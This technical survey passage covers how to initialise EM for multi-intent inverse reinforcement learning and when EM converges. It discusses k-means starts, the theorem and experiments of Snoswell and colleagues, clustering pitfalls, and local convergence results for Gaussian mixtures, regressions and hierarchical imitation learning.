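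With the original features, the mean start rewards longer trips, because average road lengths are positive. Snoswell and colleagues suggest shifting the features so that their average over all demonstrations is zero. The shift multiplies $Z(\theta)$ and the weight of every trajectory by the same factor, so the best maximum-entropy parameters stay the same. After the shift, a group that uses more toll roads than average starts with a positive weight on tolls.

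The size of the weights remains arbitrary, though. If the features change from kilometres to metres, the correct weights become 1,000 times smaller, while those from the mean start become 1,000 times larger. The maximum-likelihood start avoids this problem but requires one round of reward fitting.

### What Theorem 1 proves

The theorem covers the mean start with maximum-entropy components. It calls a solution $\epsilon$-optimal if the responsibilities change by less than $\epsilon$ at the next E-step:

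$$\frac1N\sum_{i}\sum_k\big|u_{ik}^{\text{next}}-u_{ik}\big|<\epsilon.$$

The left side is at most 2. The name is misleading, because a small value doesn't mean the solution is near the global optimum. Every stationary point of EM passes the test, including the poor fit to the drivers. A start with almost identical components also passes, because its responsibilities barely change at first, even if the components later separate.

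The theorem rests on two assumptions about the feature totals. The first concerns separation. Each type $k$ has typical and atypical trajectories, and the atypical ones make up at most a fraction $\zeta<\tfrac12$ of the type's total when the environment's own probabilities $c(\tau)$ weight each trajectory. Any typical trajectory $\tau$ of type $k$ must satisfy

$$\phi(\tau)^\top\big(\phi(\tau_a)-\phi(\tau_b)\big)\ge d$$

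for every typical trajectory $\tau_a$ of type $k$ and every trajectory $\tau_b$ that type $k$ cannot produce. In words, typical trajectories point in the direction of their own type and away from everything else. A similar margin $g$ separates the typical trajectories from the atypical ones, and atypical trajectories may violate the margins only by the same amounts. The typical trajectories must also fit inside a ball of radius $r_k$, small compared with $d$.

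The second assumption is that the clustering is mostly right. In each cluster, at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the trajectories, with $\delta<\tfrac12$, must be typical of the matching type, and the rest must be at worst atypical.

Under these assumptions, the first E-step after the mean start changes the responsibilities by at most

$$\epsilon=2\delta+2(1-\delta)\Big(1-\frac{\beta}{\beta+K-1}\Big).$$

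Here $\beta$ is a lower bound on the odds in favour of the right component. With $\tilde d=(1-2\delta)d$, $\tilde g=(1-2\delta)g$, $Q_k$ for the sum of $c(\tau)$ over the trajectories type $k$ can produce and $Q_{\sim k}$ for the sum over all others, it is the smallest value over pairs $k\ne k'$ of

$$\frac{(1-\zeta)^2e^{\tilde g}}{\zeta+(1-\zeta)e^{\tilde g}}\cdot\frac{|C_k|\,(1-\zeta)Q_{k'}e^{\tilde d}}{|C_{k'}|\big((1-\zeta)Q_ke^{\tilde d}+Q_{\sim k}\big)}\cdot e^{\tilde d-2r_k\|\Phi_k\|}.$$

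The proof starts by bounding the margin of the average $\Phi_k$. This is at least $(1-2\delta)d$, because at least $1-\delta$ of the cluster's trajectories have a margin of $d$ or more and the others have at least $-d$. Maximum-entropy probabilities depend exponentially on $\theta^\top\phi(\tau)$, so a margin in the weights becomes a large ratio of probabilities. If the right component's odds against each of the $K-1$ others are at least $\beta$, its responsibility for the trajectory is at least $\beta/(\beta+K-1)$. The total change in the trajectory's responsibilities is twice the difference between one and the right component's responsibility, which gives the second term. For misplaced trajectories the total change is at most 2, which gives the first term.

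Take three equal types with $d=6$, $2r_k\|\Phi_k\|=1$, $Q_{\sim k}=2Q_k$ and no atypical trajectories. With perfect clusters, $\epsilon$ is 0.027. With one trajectory in ten misplaced, it rises to 0.28. Wider separation brings $\epsilon$ down exponentially fast, but only to $2\delta$. (The paper's text puts the limit at $\delta$, which doesn't match its formula.)

The theorem has two weaknesses apart from the definition of $\epsilon$. It requires that no other expert could have produced the trajectories in a cluster, but a maximum-entropy expert produces every possible trajectory with some probability. It also depends on how the features are scaled. Multiplying all features by ten multiplies both $d$ and $r_k\|\Phi_k\|$ by 100, which can bring $\epsilon$ close to its limit without improving the rewards.

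So if the clusters are already right, EM's first step will mostly leave them unchanged. The theorem doesn't show that EM repairs bad clusters, or where it ends up after many steps. A later section describes other methods that cluster trajectories with a proof of exact recovery.

### Two measures of recovery

To test whether a starting point leads to the true types, researchers need data with known types and a measure that doesn't depend on how the components are numbered. Snoswell and colleagues use two measures, and lower values are better for both.

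The clustering error is the adjusted normalised information distance (ANID). It compares the fitted responsibilities $U$ with the true ones $V$:

$$\text{ANID}=1-\frac{I(U,V)-\bar I}{\max\{H(U),H(V)\}-\bar I}.$$

$I(U,V)$ is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the fitted component reduces uncertainty about the true type. $H$ is the entropy, which is larger when there are more groups of similar size, and $\bar I$ is the mutual information expected from random responsibilities. ANID is 0 for a perfect match and about 1 for one no better than chance. If one component covers two of three equal types and two duplicate components share the third, ANID is about 0.42 on a large dataset.

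The reward-ensemble error, which they call generalised expected value difference (GEVD), measures how well the learned rewards would guide a planner. For a true reward $i$ and a learned reward $j$, let $e_{ij}$ be the value an agent loses, by the standards of reward $i$, if it follows the best policy for reward $j$. Then

$$\text{GEVD}=\min_{w\ge0}\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}e_{ij},\qquad \sum_jw_{ij}=\rho_i^{\text{true}},\quad \sum_iw_{ij}=\rho_j^{\text{fitted}}.$$

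The minimum is over all ways of pairing the true types with the fitted components, and a type's share may be split among several components. Duplicate components therefore add nothing to the measure if their combined weight is right, while a component that covers two types usually adds something for both. Computing the measure requires the true rewards and a planner, so it is useful only on test problems.

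Many other studies use the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings agree completely and 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance. It requires each item to belong to a single group, so researchers must first convert soft responsibilities to hard assignments.

### The gridworld experiment

To test this initialisation with more than two types of expert, Snoswell and colleagues built a gridworld called ElementWorld. The agent has to travel from the bottom row to the top through lanes of different elements, such as water, dirt and grass. Each type of expert prefers one element. The penalty is 1 for a cell of the preferred element and 10 for a cell of any other element. Each move has a 0.1 probability of going in a random direction.

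In the main experiment, the researchers generated 100 worlds, each with three types and 100 demonstrations, and set K to its true value. They compared random starting parameters with the two LiMIIRL starts, which used k-means, and with a supervised fit given the type of every demonstration. The table gives means and 95% confidence intervals. The last three columns show results for models fitted to the training data, with likelihood and clustering error measured on 100 new demonstrations.

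| Start | EM iterations | Seconds | Negative log-likelihood | Clustering error | Reward-ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.22 ± 4.80 | 136.58 ± 39.69 | 20.05 ± 0.71 | 0.13 ± 0.07 | 6.75 ± 2.09 |
| Clusters, mean | 5.08 ± 1.13 | 21.86 ± 6.65 | 19.76 ± 0.45 | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 4.49 ± 0.98 |
| Clusters, maximum likelihood | 3.41 ± 1.40 | 33.20 ± 13.49 | 19.65 ± 0.64 | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 3.70 ± 1.11 |
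| Supervised | – | – | 19.65 ± 0.66 | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 3.65 ± 1.27 |

Compared with the random start, the clustered maximum-likelihood start cut the number of iterations by 80% and the reward error by 45%. It did about as well as knowing the types, so a better search could have gained almost nothing. The remaining reward error of 3.70 probably comes from having only about 33 demonstrations per type.

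The paper's text also reports a 90% cut in clustering error, but the table shows a drop from 0.13 to 0.03, or 77%. Rounding can't explain the difference, since even the most favourable unrounded values would give no more than 82%.

The average clustering error of 0.13 would be consistent with about one random start in four merging two types and the rest doing as well as the clustered start, but the averages alone can't confirm this.

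### Similar likelihoods, different groupings

In the table, the intervals for the random and clustered starts overlap almost entirely for likelihood, barely for reward error, and not at all for clustering error. Snoswell and colleagues conclude that the problem has many local minima with nearly equal likelihood but very different rewards. If so, the restart with the best likelihood may not be the one that recovers the experts.

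However, this experiment is indirect evidence because its intervals include differences between the 100 worlds. A program that chooses a restart compares runs on the same data, where those differences cancel. If the likelihood figures are averages per demonstration, as their size suggests, the gap of 0.40 amounts to 40 nats over 100 demonstrations, which would be easy to see within one dataset. Settling the question would require running many restarts on each dataset and checking whether the run with the highest likelihood also has the best recovery.

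On simulated Gaussian data, higher likelihood and closer agreement with the true clusters tend to go together. *A new iterative initialization of EM algorithm for Gaussian mixture models* compares three starting methods on two-dimensional mixtures with six levels of overlap. The method with the highest average likelihood also had the highest adjusted Rand index at every level. At the two lowest levels of overlap, the other two methods also ranked in the same order on both measures. But the simulated data came from the same type of model that was fitted, which is seldom true of data from human drivers.

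The run with the highest likelihood can still miss a small type of driver. If a type makes up 2% of drivers and merging it with another type lowers the log-likelihood by 2 nats for each of them, the average over all drivers falls by only 0.04 nats. A run that merges this type but splits the largest one by weather could gain more than that from the split, and so have a higher likelihood than a run that keeps the small type separate.

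On simulated data, the researcher can start one run from the true types and check whether it reaches a higher likelihood than the best restart. *Mixture Multilevel SEM vs. Multilevel SEM for comparing structural relations across groups* uses this check for a different kind of mixture, and by this standard the best of 50 random starts was a poor local maximum on only 0.1% of datasets. On real data, the researcher can compare the groupings from two restarts using ANID or the adjusted Rand index. If restarts with nearly equal likelihoods group the drivers differently, the data and model don't determine the grouping.

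### Taxi trips in Porto

Snoswell and colleagues also applied the method to GPS logs from taxis in Porto, on a map with 292,604 road segments. The 24 features recorded the kilometres driven by type of road, number of lanes and region of the city. The researchers used a Gaussian mixture that estimates the number of clusters to choose K = 3. They then trained on 1,000 trips and tested on 8,000, and repeated this for a total of eight runs.

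| Start | EM iterations | Minutes | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.33 ± 1.51 | 198 ± 80 | 305.37 ± 3.17 |
| Clusters, mean | 4.17 ± 1.10 | 243 ± 64 | 303.99 ± 3.17 |
| Clusters, maximum likelihood | 1.17 ± 0.60 | 68 ± 34 | 305.55 ± 1.20 |

The maximum-likelihood start saved about 130 minutes, but the mean start saved no time. Snoswell and colleagues attribute the lack of speed-up to weak separation between the clusters, which seriously violates the theorem's assumption. The arbitrary size of the mean start's weights may also have contributed.

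The actual saving may be less than 130 minutes. All three starts took 58 to 60 minutes per iteration, so the times appear to leave out the initial reward fit, which takes roughly as much work as one more iteration.

No start gave a clearly better likelihood, and the learned rewards were largely similar. The true types are unknown, so the experiment cannot show whether any start recovered them. The results suggest that clustering helps less when EM from a random start already finishes in three or four rounds.

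Starting from clusters also helps little when there are only two types. Snoswell and colleagues used their clusters to initialise a gradient-based IRL method on a puddle world with two types, and found no significant improvement. They suggest that the problem was too simple, or that knowing which agent produced each trajectory had already made it easier. The first explanation agrees with the theory for Gaussians, where poor local optima of the merged kind occur only with three or more types.

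### When the clusters follow something else

Feature totals depend on the length of the trip as well as the driver's preferences. Suppose some drivers spend 20% of their distance on toll roads and others 50%, and both groups make trips of 4 km and 20 km. The four kinds of trip, written as kilometres of toll road and free road, are (0.8, 3.2), (2, 2), (4, 16) and (10, 10). With one trip of each kind and two clusters, grouping by length gives a total squared distance to the cluster means of 37, while grouping by driver gives 151. K-means will therefore separate short trips from long ones.

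Dividing by trip length fixes this example, but it hides whether a driver took a detour. A more careful correction would subtract from each trip's totals those that a single pooled model expects for the same start and destination, leaving only what is unusual about the trip.

*IDIL* (2024), a method for imitating experts with unrecorded intents, starts from the same difficulty. An expert's behaviour depends on both the starting place and the intent, but only the starting place is easy to observe. The Porto features make the two easy to confuse because they include the region of the city. Some of the learned rewards assign higher reward to different suburbs, which could reflect where passengers wanted to go.

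A misleading clustering does not always ruin the fit. If the clusters follow trip length, each contains a mixture of driver types, so the components start out similar, much as they do with random responsibilities. EM can still separate the types if its likelihood accounts for the start and destination. But if the clusters follow geography and the reward has features for location, EM can improve the likelihood by keeping those clusters.

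#### Same reward, different routes

Drivers with the same intention can also behave differently. Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020), in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions*, use a puddle world in which one agent goes up around the water and another goes down. Both routes are equally good for an agent that wants to stay dry. Clustering by position would separate these agents, whereas clustering by the number of puddle cells they enter would group them together.

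Whether two agents' demonstrations belong in the same cluster depends on the purpose. Imitating their routes may call for two policies, but learning rewards benefits from pooling the data. In the experiment by Ramponi and colleagues, data from the first agent alone did not give the correct reward weights, while data from both agents did.

#### Overlapping types

Experts of different types often act the same way for most of a demonstration. *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations* (Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman, 2022) gives the example of drivers to three destinations who all use the same road up to the first exit. Actions on the shared road don't help identify a driver's destination, but they can outweigh the actions that do when features are totalled over the whole trip.

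Suppose two types of driver take the main road with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at five junctions, and both choose at random at 95 others. Their average counts of main roads differ by 4, with a standard deviation of 4.9 within each type, so clustering on the count puts about a third of drivers in the wrong group. Using only the five informative junctions would classify 99% of drivers correctly. With enough trips, EM can correct the clustering errors if its components have separate probabilities for each junction, because after the first refit the components already differ at those five. EM can't correct the errors if the components use a reward that depends only on the total count.

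In ElementWorld, Snoswell and colleagues increased the overlap by raising the probability of a random move to 0.2. All the methods did worse, but k-means clusters still gave the best start. K-means generally did better than a Gaussian mixture, even with more overlap, where the mixture's softer assignments might have seemed safer.

#### Unequal groups and a wrong K

K-means minimises the total squared distance between data points and their cluster centres, so it can fit a small group badly if that fits a large one better. Suppose there are two round groups of drivers five standard deviations apart, with 2% of drivers in the smaller one. In units of the variance within a group, the correct grouping has an average squared distance of about 1 along the line between them. Splitting the large group in half and attaching the small one to the nearer half lowers this to 0.72. Better seeds won't help,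 because the wrong grouping has the lower total.

Snoswell and colleagues tested groups of unequal size and found that k-means clusters still gave the best start, while Gaussian-mixture clusters were particularly sensitive to the imbalance. But they didn't test very rare types. In their most uneven setting, three types would have shares of about 51%, 31% and 18%.

Clustering returns K groups whether or not the data contain K types. With three true types and K between 1 and 5, the LiMIIRL initialisation helped most when K was 3 or less. When K exceeds the number of types, the clusters split a type before EM begins, and EM is unlikely to merge the parts.

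### Clusters of learned embeddings

Features are hard to pick by hand for robots with continuous movements. Recent work instead trains a network to turn each trajectory into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to be similar for similar behaviour. In CoMI-IRL, the method of Mone and colleagues, the network processes each trajectory twice, with different parts of the network switched off each time. Training brings the two resulting embeddings closer together and moves them away from the embeddings of other trajectories. The program then links each embedding to its nearest neighbours, finds tightly connected groups, and learns one reward per group. CoMI-IRL doesn't need K to be set in advance, but it doesn't run EM after clustering, so mistakes in the clustering remain.

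Mone and colleagues tested it on five simulated robots, with 100 demonstrations for each type. The table shows the adjusted Rand index for k-means on the raw trajectories and for the learned embeddings.

| Robot | True types | K-means, K = 3 | K-means, K = 6 | K-means, K = 12 | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Pusher | 6 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
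| Walker2D | 3 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

With the correct K, k-means clustered the Pusher and Hopper demonstrations perfectly, so a learned embedding is unnecessary if the raw trajectories already form clear groups. For the other three robots, the embeddings raised the index by 0.33 to 0.37 over k-means with the correct K.

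On Reacher, a two-jointed arm with six targets, the method found twelve clusters and scored 0.63. The arm can reach each target with its elbow up or down, and the method consistently separated the two. Splitting six equal types exactly in half would give an index of 0.62, so nearly all of the lost score comes from this extra split rather than from mixing up targets.

The split made the learned rewards less accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rewards from single clusters were 0.71 away from the true reward, and combining the two rewards for each target reduced the distance to 0.54. As in the puddle world, the clusters had separated two ways of moving that shared one underlying goal.

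Embeddings can also separate demonstrators by ability. *On Learning Informative Trajectory Embeddings for Imitation, Classification and Regression* (2025) uses them to distinguish low, medium and expert skill in Hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah. If demonstrators differ in both skill and aim, fitting one reward per cluster might assign different goals to clumsy and skilled drivers who want the same thing.

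These tests used equal-sized groups of demonstrations from policies trained for the purpose. Mone and colleagues warn that the groups are harder to find when their sizes are more unequal, and that differences between people's behaviour may be subtler.

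## How close a start must be for EM to succeed

A good clustering puts each component roughly where it belongs, and EM then corrects the remaining error. How much error EM can correct depends on the size of the basin of attraction around the true parameters. Results on *local convergence* give a distance $r$ such that, from any start within $r$ of the truth, each round of EM multiplies the remaining error by at most a fixed factor $\kappa<1$, until the error is about as small as the noise in a finite dataset allows. EM does not need a close start for a mixture of two equally common Gaussians, but it does for mixtures of three or more, because they can have poor local optima.

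### The contraction argument

Let $M(\theta)$ be the result of one round of EM from $\theta$ with unlimited data, and $M_n(\theta)$ the result with $n$ data items. In *Statistical guarantees for the EM algorithm*, Balakrishnan, Wainwright and Yu (2014) first show that $M$ moves $\theta$ towards the true parameters, and then that $M_n$ stays close to $M$.

Write $Q(\theta'\mid\theta)$ for the objective of the M-step, the average log-likelihood of $\theta'$ with responsibilities computed from $\theta$. The true parameters $\theta^*$ maximise $Q(\cdot\mid\theta^*)$, so EM stays at the truth once it gets there. Two numbers describe what happens nearby:

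- $\lambda$ is the smallest curvature of $Q(\cdot\mid\theta^*)$. It is large if the data would determine the parameters sharply, given the right responsibilities.
- $\gamma$ limits how much wrong responsibilities distort the M-step. For every $\theta$ within $r$ of the truth, the gradients of $Q(\cdot\mid\theta^*)$ and $Q(\cdot\mid\theta)$ at the point $M(\theta)$ differ by at most $\gamma\|\theta-\theta^*\|$.

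Since $M(\theta)$ maximises $Q(\cdot\mid\theta)$, the second of those gradients is zero. Therefore

$$\lambda\,\|M(\theta)-\theta^*\|\;\le\;\|\nabla Q(M(\theta)\mid\theta^*)\|\;\le\;\gamma\,\|\theta-\theta^*\|,$$

and the error shrinks by the factor $\kappa=\gamma/\lambda$ if $\gamma<\lambda$. When the expert types are far apart, a small error in the parameters hardly changes the responsibilities, so $\gamma$ is small. When they overlap, $\gamma$ can be as large as $\lambda$ and the argument gives nothing.

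For the second half, suppose $M_n$ and $M$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere within $r$ of the truth. The error after each round is then at most $\kappa$ times the old error plus $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon\le(1-\kappa)r$, EM cannot leave the region, and adding up the rounds gives

$$\|\theta_t-\theta^*\|\;\le\;\kappa^t\,\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\kappa}.$$

The last term is the noise floor. Further rounds don't lower it, but more data does.

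Many proofs assume that EM gets a fresh batch of data in every round, although practitioners almost never run it this way. The assumption makes the second half easier because the noise in each round is then independent of the estimate from the previous one.

### A numerical example

Suppose two equally common types of driver each pass five junctions. One type takes the main road with probability $p$, the other with probability $1-p$, and the true value is $p=0.7$. If a driver takes $m$ main roads and $u$ is the responsibility of the first component, the M-step sets the new $p$ to the average over drivers of

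$$\frac{u\,m+(1-u)(5-m)}{5}.$$

With unlimited data we can calculate this average exactly. For comparison, suppose that in a log of 200 drivers, 40 make the same choice at all five junctions, 80 at four and 80 at three. The expected numbers are about 34, 78 and 88, so the differences are ordinary sampling noise.

| Round | Estimate, unlimited data | Error | Estimate, 200 drivers | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
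| 0 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.725 | 0.025 | 0.740 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.708 | 0.008 | 0.728 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.703 | 0.003 | 0.725 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.701 | 0.001 | 0.724 | 0.024 |

Within 0.1 of the truth, the unlimited-data update multiplies the error by at most 0.625, a maximum reached at $p=0.6$. The two updates differ by at most 0.016 in this region, so the theorem bounds the noise floor by $0.016/0.375=0.042$. The actual floor is 0.024. With only 20 drivers, the typical difference between the updates would be about three times as large, which violates the condition $\varepsilon\le0.0375$. The theorem would then no longer apply, although EM might still end up near 0.7.

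EM progresses more slowly from the other side. A start at 0.55 reduces the error only from 0.150 to 0.122 in the first round, and a start at 0.5 makes the components identical, so EM never changes the estimates. The permitted distance must therefore be less than 0.2, half the gap between the two types.

### Mixtures of many Gaussians

For two equally common Gaussians centred at opposite points, Balakrishnan and colleagues allow the initial estimate of a centre to be wrong by up to an eighth of the distance between the centres. Later work extended the argument to any number of components. *The EM Algorithm gives Sample-Optimality for Learning Mixtures of Well-Separated Gaussians* (Kwon and Caramanis, 2020) treats spherical Gaussians with unknown weights and variances. *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Learning Gaussian Mixture Models by EM* (Segol and Nadler, 2021) gives the largest region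 of starting points, but assumes known weights and a known common variance. *Convergence and Optimality of the EM Algorithm Under Multi-Component Gaussian Mixture Models* (Bing, Kong and Li, 2025) allows unknown weights and an unknown covariance matrix shared by all components.

In the table, distances are in standard deviations, $\Delta_{\min}$ and $\Delta_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest distances between true centres, and $\rho_{\min}$ is the smallest true weight.

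| Result | Separation required | Permitted error in each starting centre |
|---|---|---|
| Kwon and Caramanis, equal weights and variances | $\Delta_{\min}\ge C\sqrt{\log K}$, with $C\ge64$ | 1/16 of the distance to the nearest other centre |
| Segol and Nadler, equal weights | $\Delta_{\min}$ of order $\sqrt{\log K}$ | Any fixed fraction below 1/2 of the distance to the nearest other centre |
| Bing and colleagues | $\Delta_{\min}^2$ of order $\log(\Delta_{\max}/\Delta_{\min})+\log(1/\rho_{\min})$ | About 1/5 of $\Delta_{\min}$, or less if the covariance also starts out wrong |

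The natural limit on how far a starting centre can be from its true centre is half the distance between the true centres. If two components of equal weight both start midway between two true centres, they are identical, and EM cannot separate them.

The proofs require more separation between centres when they allow starts from a larger region. With three equally common types, Segol and Nadler's formula requires centres 21 standard deviations apart if each start may be wrong by up to 1/16 of the distance to the nearest other centre. The requirement rises to 54 at 1/4 and 399 at 0.45. The number of types matters much less. With ten types and a fraction of 1/16, the requirement is 24. Most real data are far less separated than this. The drivers who turn left at 40% and 60% of junctions would need roughly 2,700 junctions each to be 21 standard deviations apart.

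EM probably needs much less than this. Segol and Nadler ran it on 64 Gaussians in 64 dimensions. The centres were close together for a problem of that size, and the starting errors were 0.45 of the distance to the nearest other centre. All 12 runs ended close to the truth. In another simulation, with five Gaussians, EM succeeded even when the starting errors were within 0.00001 of the one-half limit. Segol and Nadler conjecture that the required separation need not grow as the starting error approaches a half.

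The $\sqrt{\log K}$ itself is harder to remove. According to a 2017 result by Regev and Vijayaraghavan, which all three papers cite, no method can learn some mixtures with separation below that order from a number of samples polynomial in $K$. This limit is on the amount of data, so with unlimited data and a close enough start, EM may still converge at smaller separations.

#### Rare types and distant types

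Rare types make the conditions stricter in two ways. The required separation grows with $\log(1/\rho_{\min})$, which is a mild increase. But each starting weight must also be within a constant fraction, usually half, of its true value. If 2% of drivers belong to a type, its component must start with a weight between 1% and 3%. The common default of equal weights, 33% for three components, is far outside this range, so the theorems don't apply, though EM may still succeed.

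A very distant type makes a good start harder to find from scratch, and it created the poor optimum in the three-Gaussian example. But it doesn't make the requirements on EM much stricter near the truth, because the largest distance between types appears only inside a logarithm in Bing and colleagues' condition.

In $d$ dimensions, the error in the centres settles at the order of $\sqrt{d/(n\rho_{\min})}$, apart from logarithmic factors. This is about as low as one could hope for, since knowing all the labels would give the same order of error for the rarest type.

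#### What this means for clusters and random seeds

The limits on initial error imply roughly how accurate the clustering must be. If a share $\delta$ of a cluster belongs to the nearest other type, and those demonstrations are typical of that type, the cluster's mean is off by about $\delta$ times the distance between the two types. A limit of 1/16 of that distance then allows about 6% of the cluster to be misplaced, and a limit just below 1/2 allows nearly half. If the misplaced demonstrations come from a type further away, the share allowed is smaller.

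Kwon and Caramanis prove that one round of k-means can widen the region of starting points from which their version of EM succeeds. If each starting centre is off by at most a quarter of the distance to the nearest other centre, k-means produces centres within four standard deviations of the truth, along with good enough weights and variances, so there is no need to guess the weights. Bing and colleagues also allow EM to start from a rough labelling of the data instead of parameter estimates.

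Single demonstrations make worse seeds. A random data point lies about $\sqrt d$ standard deviations from its own centre, which is 4.9 for data with 24 features, like the Porto trips. A seed this far away is within half the distance to the nearest other centre only if the centres are at least 9.8 standard deviations apart, and within 1/16 of that distance only if they are at least 78 apart. Averaging 25 demonstrations of the same type reduces the error to about one standard deviation.

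Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Is √d Separation Necessary for Gradient EM to Learn Gaussian Mixtures*, prove that this problem occurs in the version of EM that takes gradient steps only on the centres. For separation equal to any power of $d$ below $\sqrt d$, there are mixtures on which starting from random data points nearly always gives a poor fit for exponentially many steps, even with some extra components. They conclude that the main difficulty for EM is in the early rounds, before it is close to the truth. However, the proof requires more than $1000^{1500}$ dimensions, so the result is about the limit of very high dimension and not about any real dataset. Zhou and colleagues showed that above $\sqrt d$, extra components can make random seeds work.

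None of these local theorems gives a way to find the start it requires. Kwon and Caramanis prove that an existing method can get within a quarter of the distance using close to the minimum amount of data, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

### Mixtures of linear regressions

In a mixture of regressions, each type responds differently to the same situation. A situation has features $x$, and type $k$ responds with $y=\beta_k^\top x$ plus noise. This model is closer to a steering policy than a cloud of points is, because the relation between situation and action identifies the type.

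#### Two opposite types

For two equally common types with opposite coefficients, $\beta^*$ and $-\beta^*$, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved that EM converges from starts within $\|\beta^*\|/32$ of the true coefficients if the noise is small enough. *Global Convergence of EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Two Component Linear Regression* assumes standard Gaussian features and a known noise variance, and proves that EM with unlimited data converges from a random start at any noise level.

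As with two Gaussians, the proof tracks the angle between the estimate and the true $\beta^*$ rather than distance alone, because the distance can grow in the first rounds. Once EM has left the region where the two are nearly perpendicular, the angle falls below 60 degrees and then below 22.5 degrees, after which the distance shrinks by a constant factor per round. For finite data, the theorem assumes fresh samples in each round.

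We can bring two equally common types with arbitrary coefficients close to this form by fitting a single regression to the pooled data and subtracting its predictions. The regression estimates the average of the two coefficient vectors, so the subtraction leaves two types with nearly opposite coefficients. The theorem does not cover the error in that regression.

#### Many types

For $K\ge3$ the only guarantee is local. *EM Converges for a Mixture of Many Linear Regressions* (Kwon and Caramanis, 2019) again assumes standard Gaussian features and a known noise variance. With equal weights, the true coefficient vectors must be at least on the order of $K$ noise standard deviations apart, ignoring logarithmic factors. The initial estimate of each vector must be within about $1/K$ times the smallest distance between any two true vectors, and the initial estimate of each weight must be off by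 no more than half the true weight. EM then converges at a constant rate if every round uses fresh data.

These conditions are much stricter than those for Gaussians because two regressions predict nearly the same response in some situations, however different their coefficients are. If two equally common types have coefficient vectors 10 noise standard deviations apart, assigning each item to the likelier type would be wrong 6.3% of the time, even with the true parameters. For two Gaussians with centres 10 standard deviations apart, the error rate is 3 in 10 million. For regressions, the share of ambiguous items falls only in proportion to $1/\Delta$, and each of the $K-1$ other types adds some. This may be why the proof needs a separation that grows with $K$. Kwon and Caramanis leave open whether that growth is necessary.

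This calculation treats each decision as a separate item. If one driver of a fixed type supplies many decisions, the ambiguous situations matter less, because the others identify the driver's type. The theorem doesn't cover that case, though it is the usual one for demonstrations.

Here, tensor methods, which work from averages of products of the data, can supply a close enough start if the $K$ coefficient vectors are linearly independent. This condition rules out, for example, three types whose coefficient vectors all lie in one plane through the origin.

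### Mixtures of experts and logistic models

In a mixture of experts, where "expert" means a component rather than a demonstrator, the mixture weights depend on the situation. A second model, the gate, predicts from observable features which component will act. Logistic components model choices between two options, as in preference labels.

Take two opposite components. In situation $x$ the hidden type is $z=\pm1$ with probability $\sigma(z\,w^\top x)$, and the choice is $y=\pm1$ with probability $\sigma(yz\,\beta^\top x)$. Let $\theta=(w,\beta)$, let $L(\theta)$ be the average negative log-likelihood, and let $p_\theta$ be the joint distribution of type and choice, given the observed situations. The logarithm of $p_\theta$ is linear in $\theta$ except for a normalising term that does not depend on $z$ or $y$. The gap between this term and its tangent is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,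 a measure of how much two distributions differ. An EM round is therefore exactly

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\Big\{\nabla L(\theta_t)^\top(\theta-\theta_t)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_t}\,\|\,p_{\theta}\big)\Big\}.$$

Each EM update is a step of mirror descent, a form of gradient descent that measures step size by something other than straight-line distance. EM moves down the slope of the loss with a penalty for changing the predicted types and choices, so rescaling the parameters doesn't change its path.

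From any start, each round of EM lowers the loss by at least $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta_{t+1}}\|p_{\theta_t})$. If the loss can fall by at most 1 nat in total, at least one of the first 100 rounds changes the joint distribution by no more than 0.01 nats. EM must therefore slow down eventually, but it may do so at a poor optimum.

The second conclusion is local and assumes that EM stays in a convex region around the truth where the curvature of $L$ is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of what it would be if the types were recorded. The excess loss after $t$ rounds is then at most $(1-\alpha)^t\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta_0}\|p_{\theta^*})$. Here $1-\alpha$ is the largest share of information lost because the types are missing, which Dempster and colleagues linked to EM's speed in 1977.

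The driver example is a case of this model with a constant gate and several choices per driver. Near $p=0.7$, 37% of the information is missing with five junctions per driver, so in the first half of the table the ratio of each error to the previous one approaches 0.37. With ten junctions, 15% of the information is missing. With one junction, all of it is missing, because half of all drivers take the main road whatever $p$ is. EM then returns its starting value, however close that is to the true value. A gate can help only if observable features predict the type.

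Any start in a region with a positive $\alpha$ is therefore close enough. This argument gives no way to find that region, and checking it requires the true parameters. The exact form above also requires the components to be opposite. With general logistic components, the normalising term varies with the type, and EM becomes mirror descent on a curved set of permitted distributions. The share of missing information still determines how fast EM converges near the true parameters, but the bound for a whole region no longer follows directly.

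### Hierarchical imitation learning

The guarantee closest to learning policies from demonstrations concerns a single expert who switches between skills. *Provable Hierarchical Imitation Learning via EM*, by Zhang and Paschalidis, uses the options framework, in which an option is a skill that lasts for several steps. A high-level policy chooses the option, a low-level policy chooses actions under it, and a third policy decides when it ends. The demonstrations contain only states and actions, so EM infers the options with a variant of the Baum–Welch algorithm and then refits all three policies.

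The proof assumes that:

- the numbers of states, actions and options are finite, and the expert's policies have exactly the form that EM fits;
- every choice has positive probability, and the policies vary smoothly with their parameters;
- some action leads from any state to any other in one step;
- the recording begins after the process has settled into its long-run behaviour;
- within distance $r$ of the truth, each M-step has a single solution and the objective with the right responsibilities is strongly concave.

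It also changes the options framework so that, even when an option should continue, the expert draws a new option at random with known probability $\zeta$. This makes the effect of the past fade over time, so one long recording can replace many independent ones. Without these random draws, an expert could stay in one option indefinitely.

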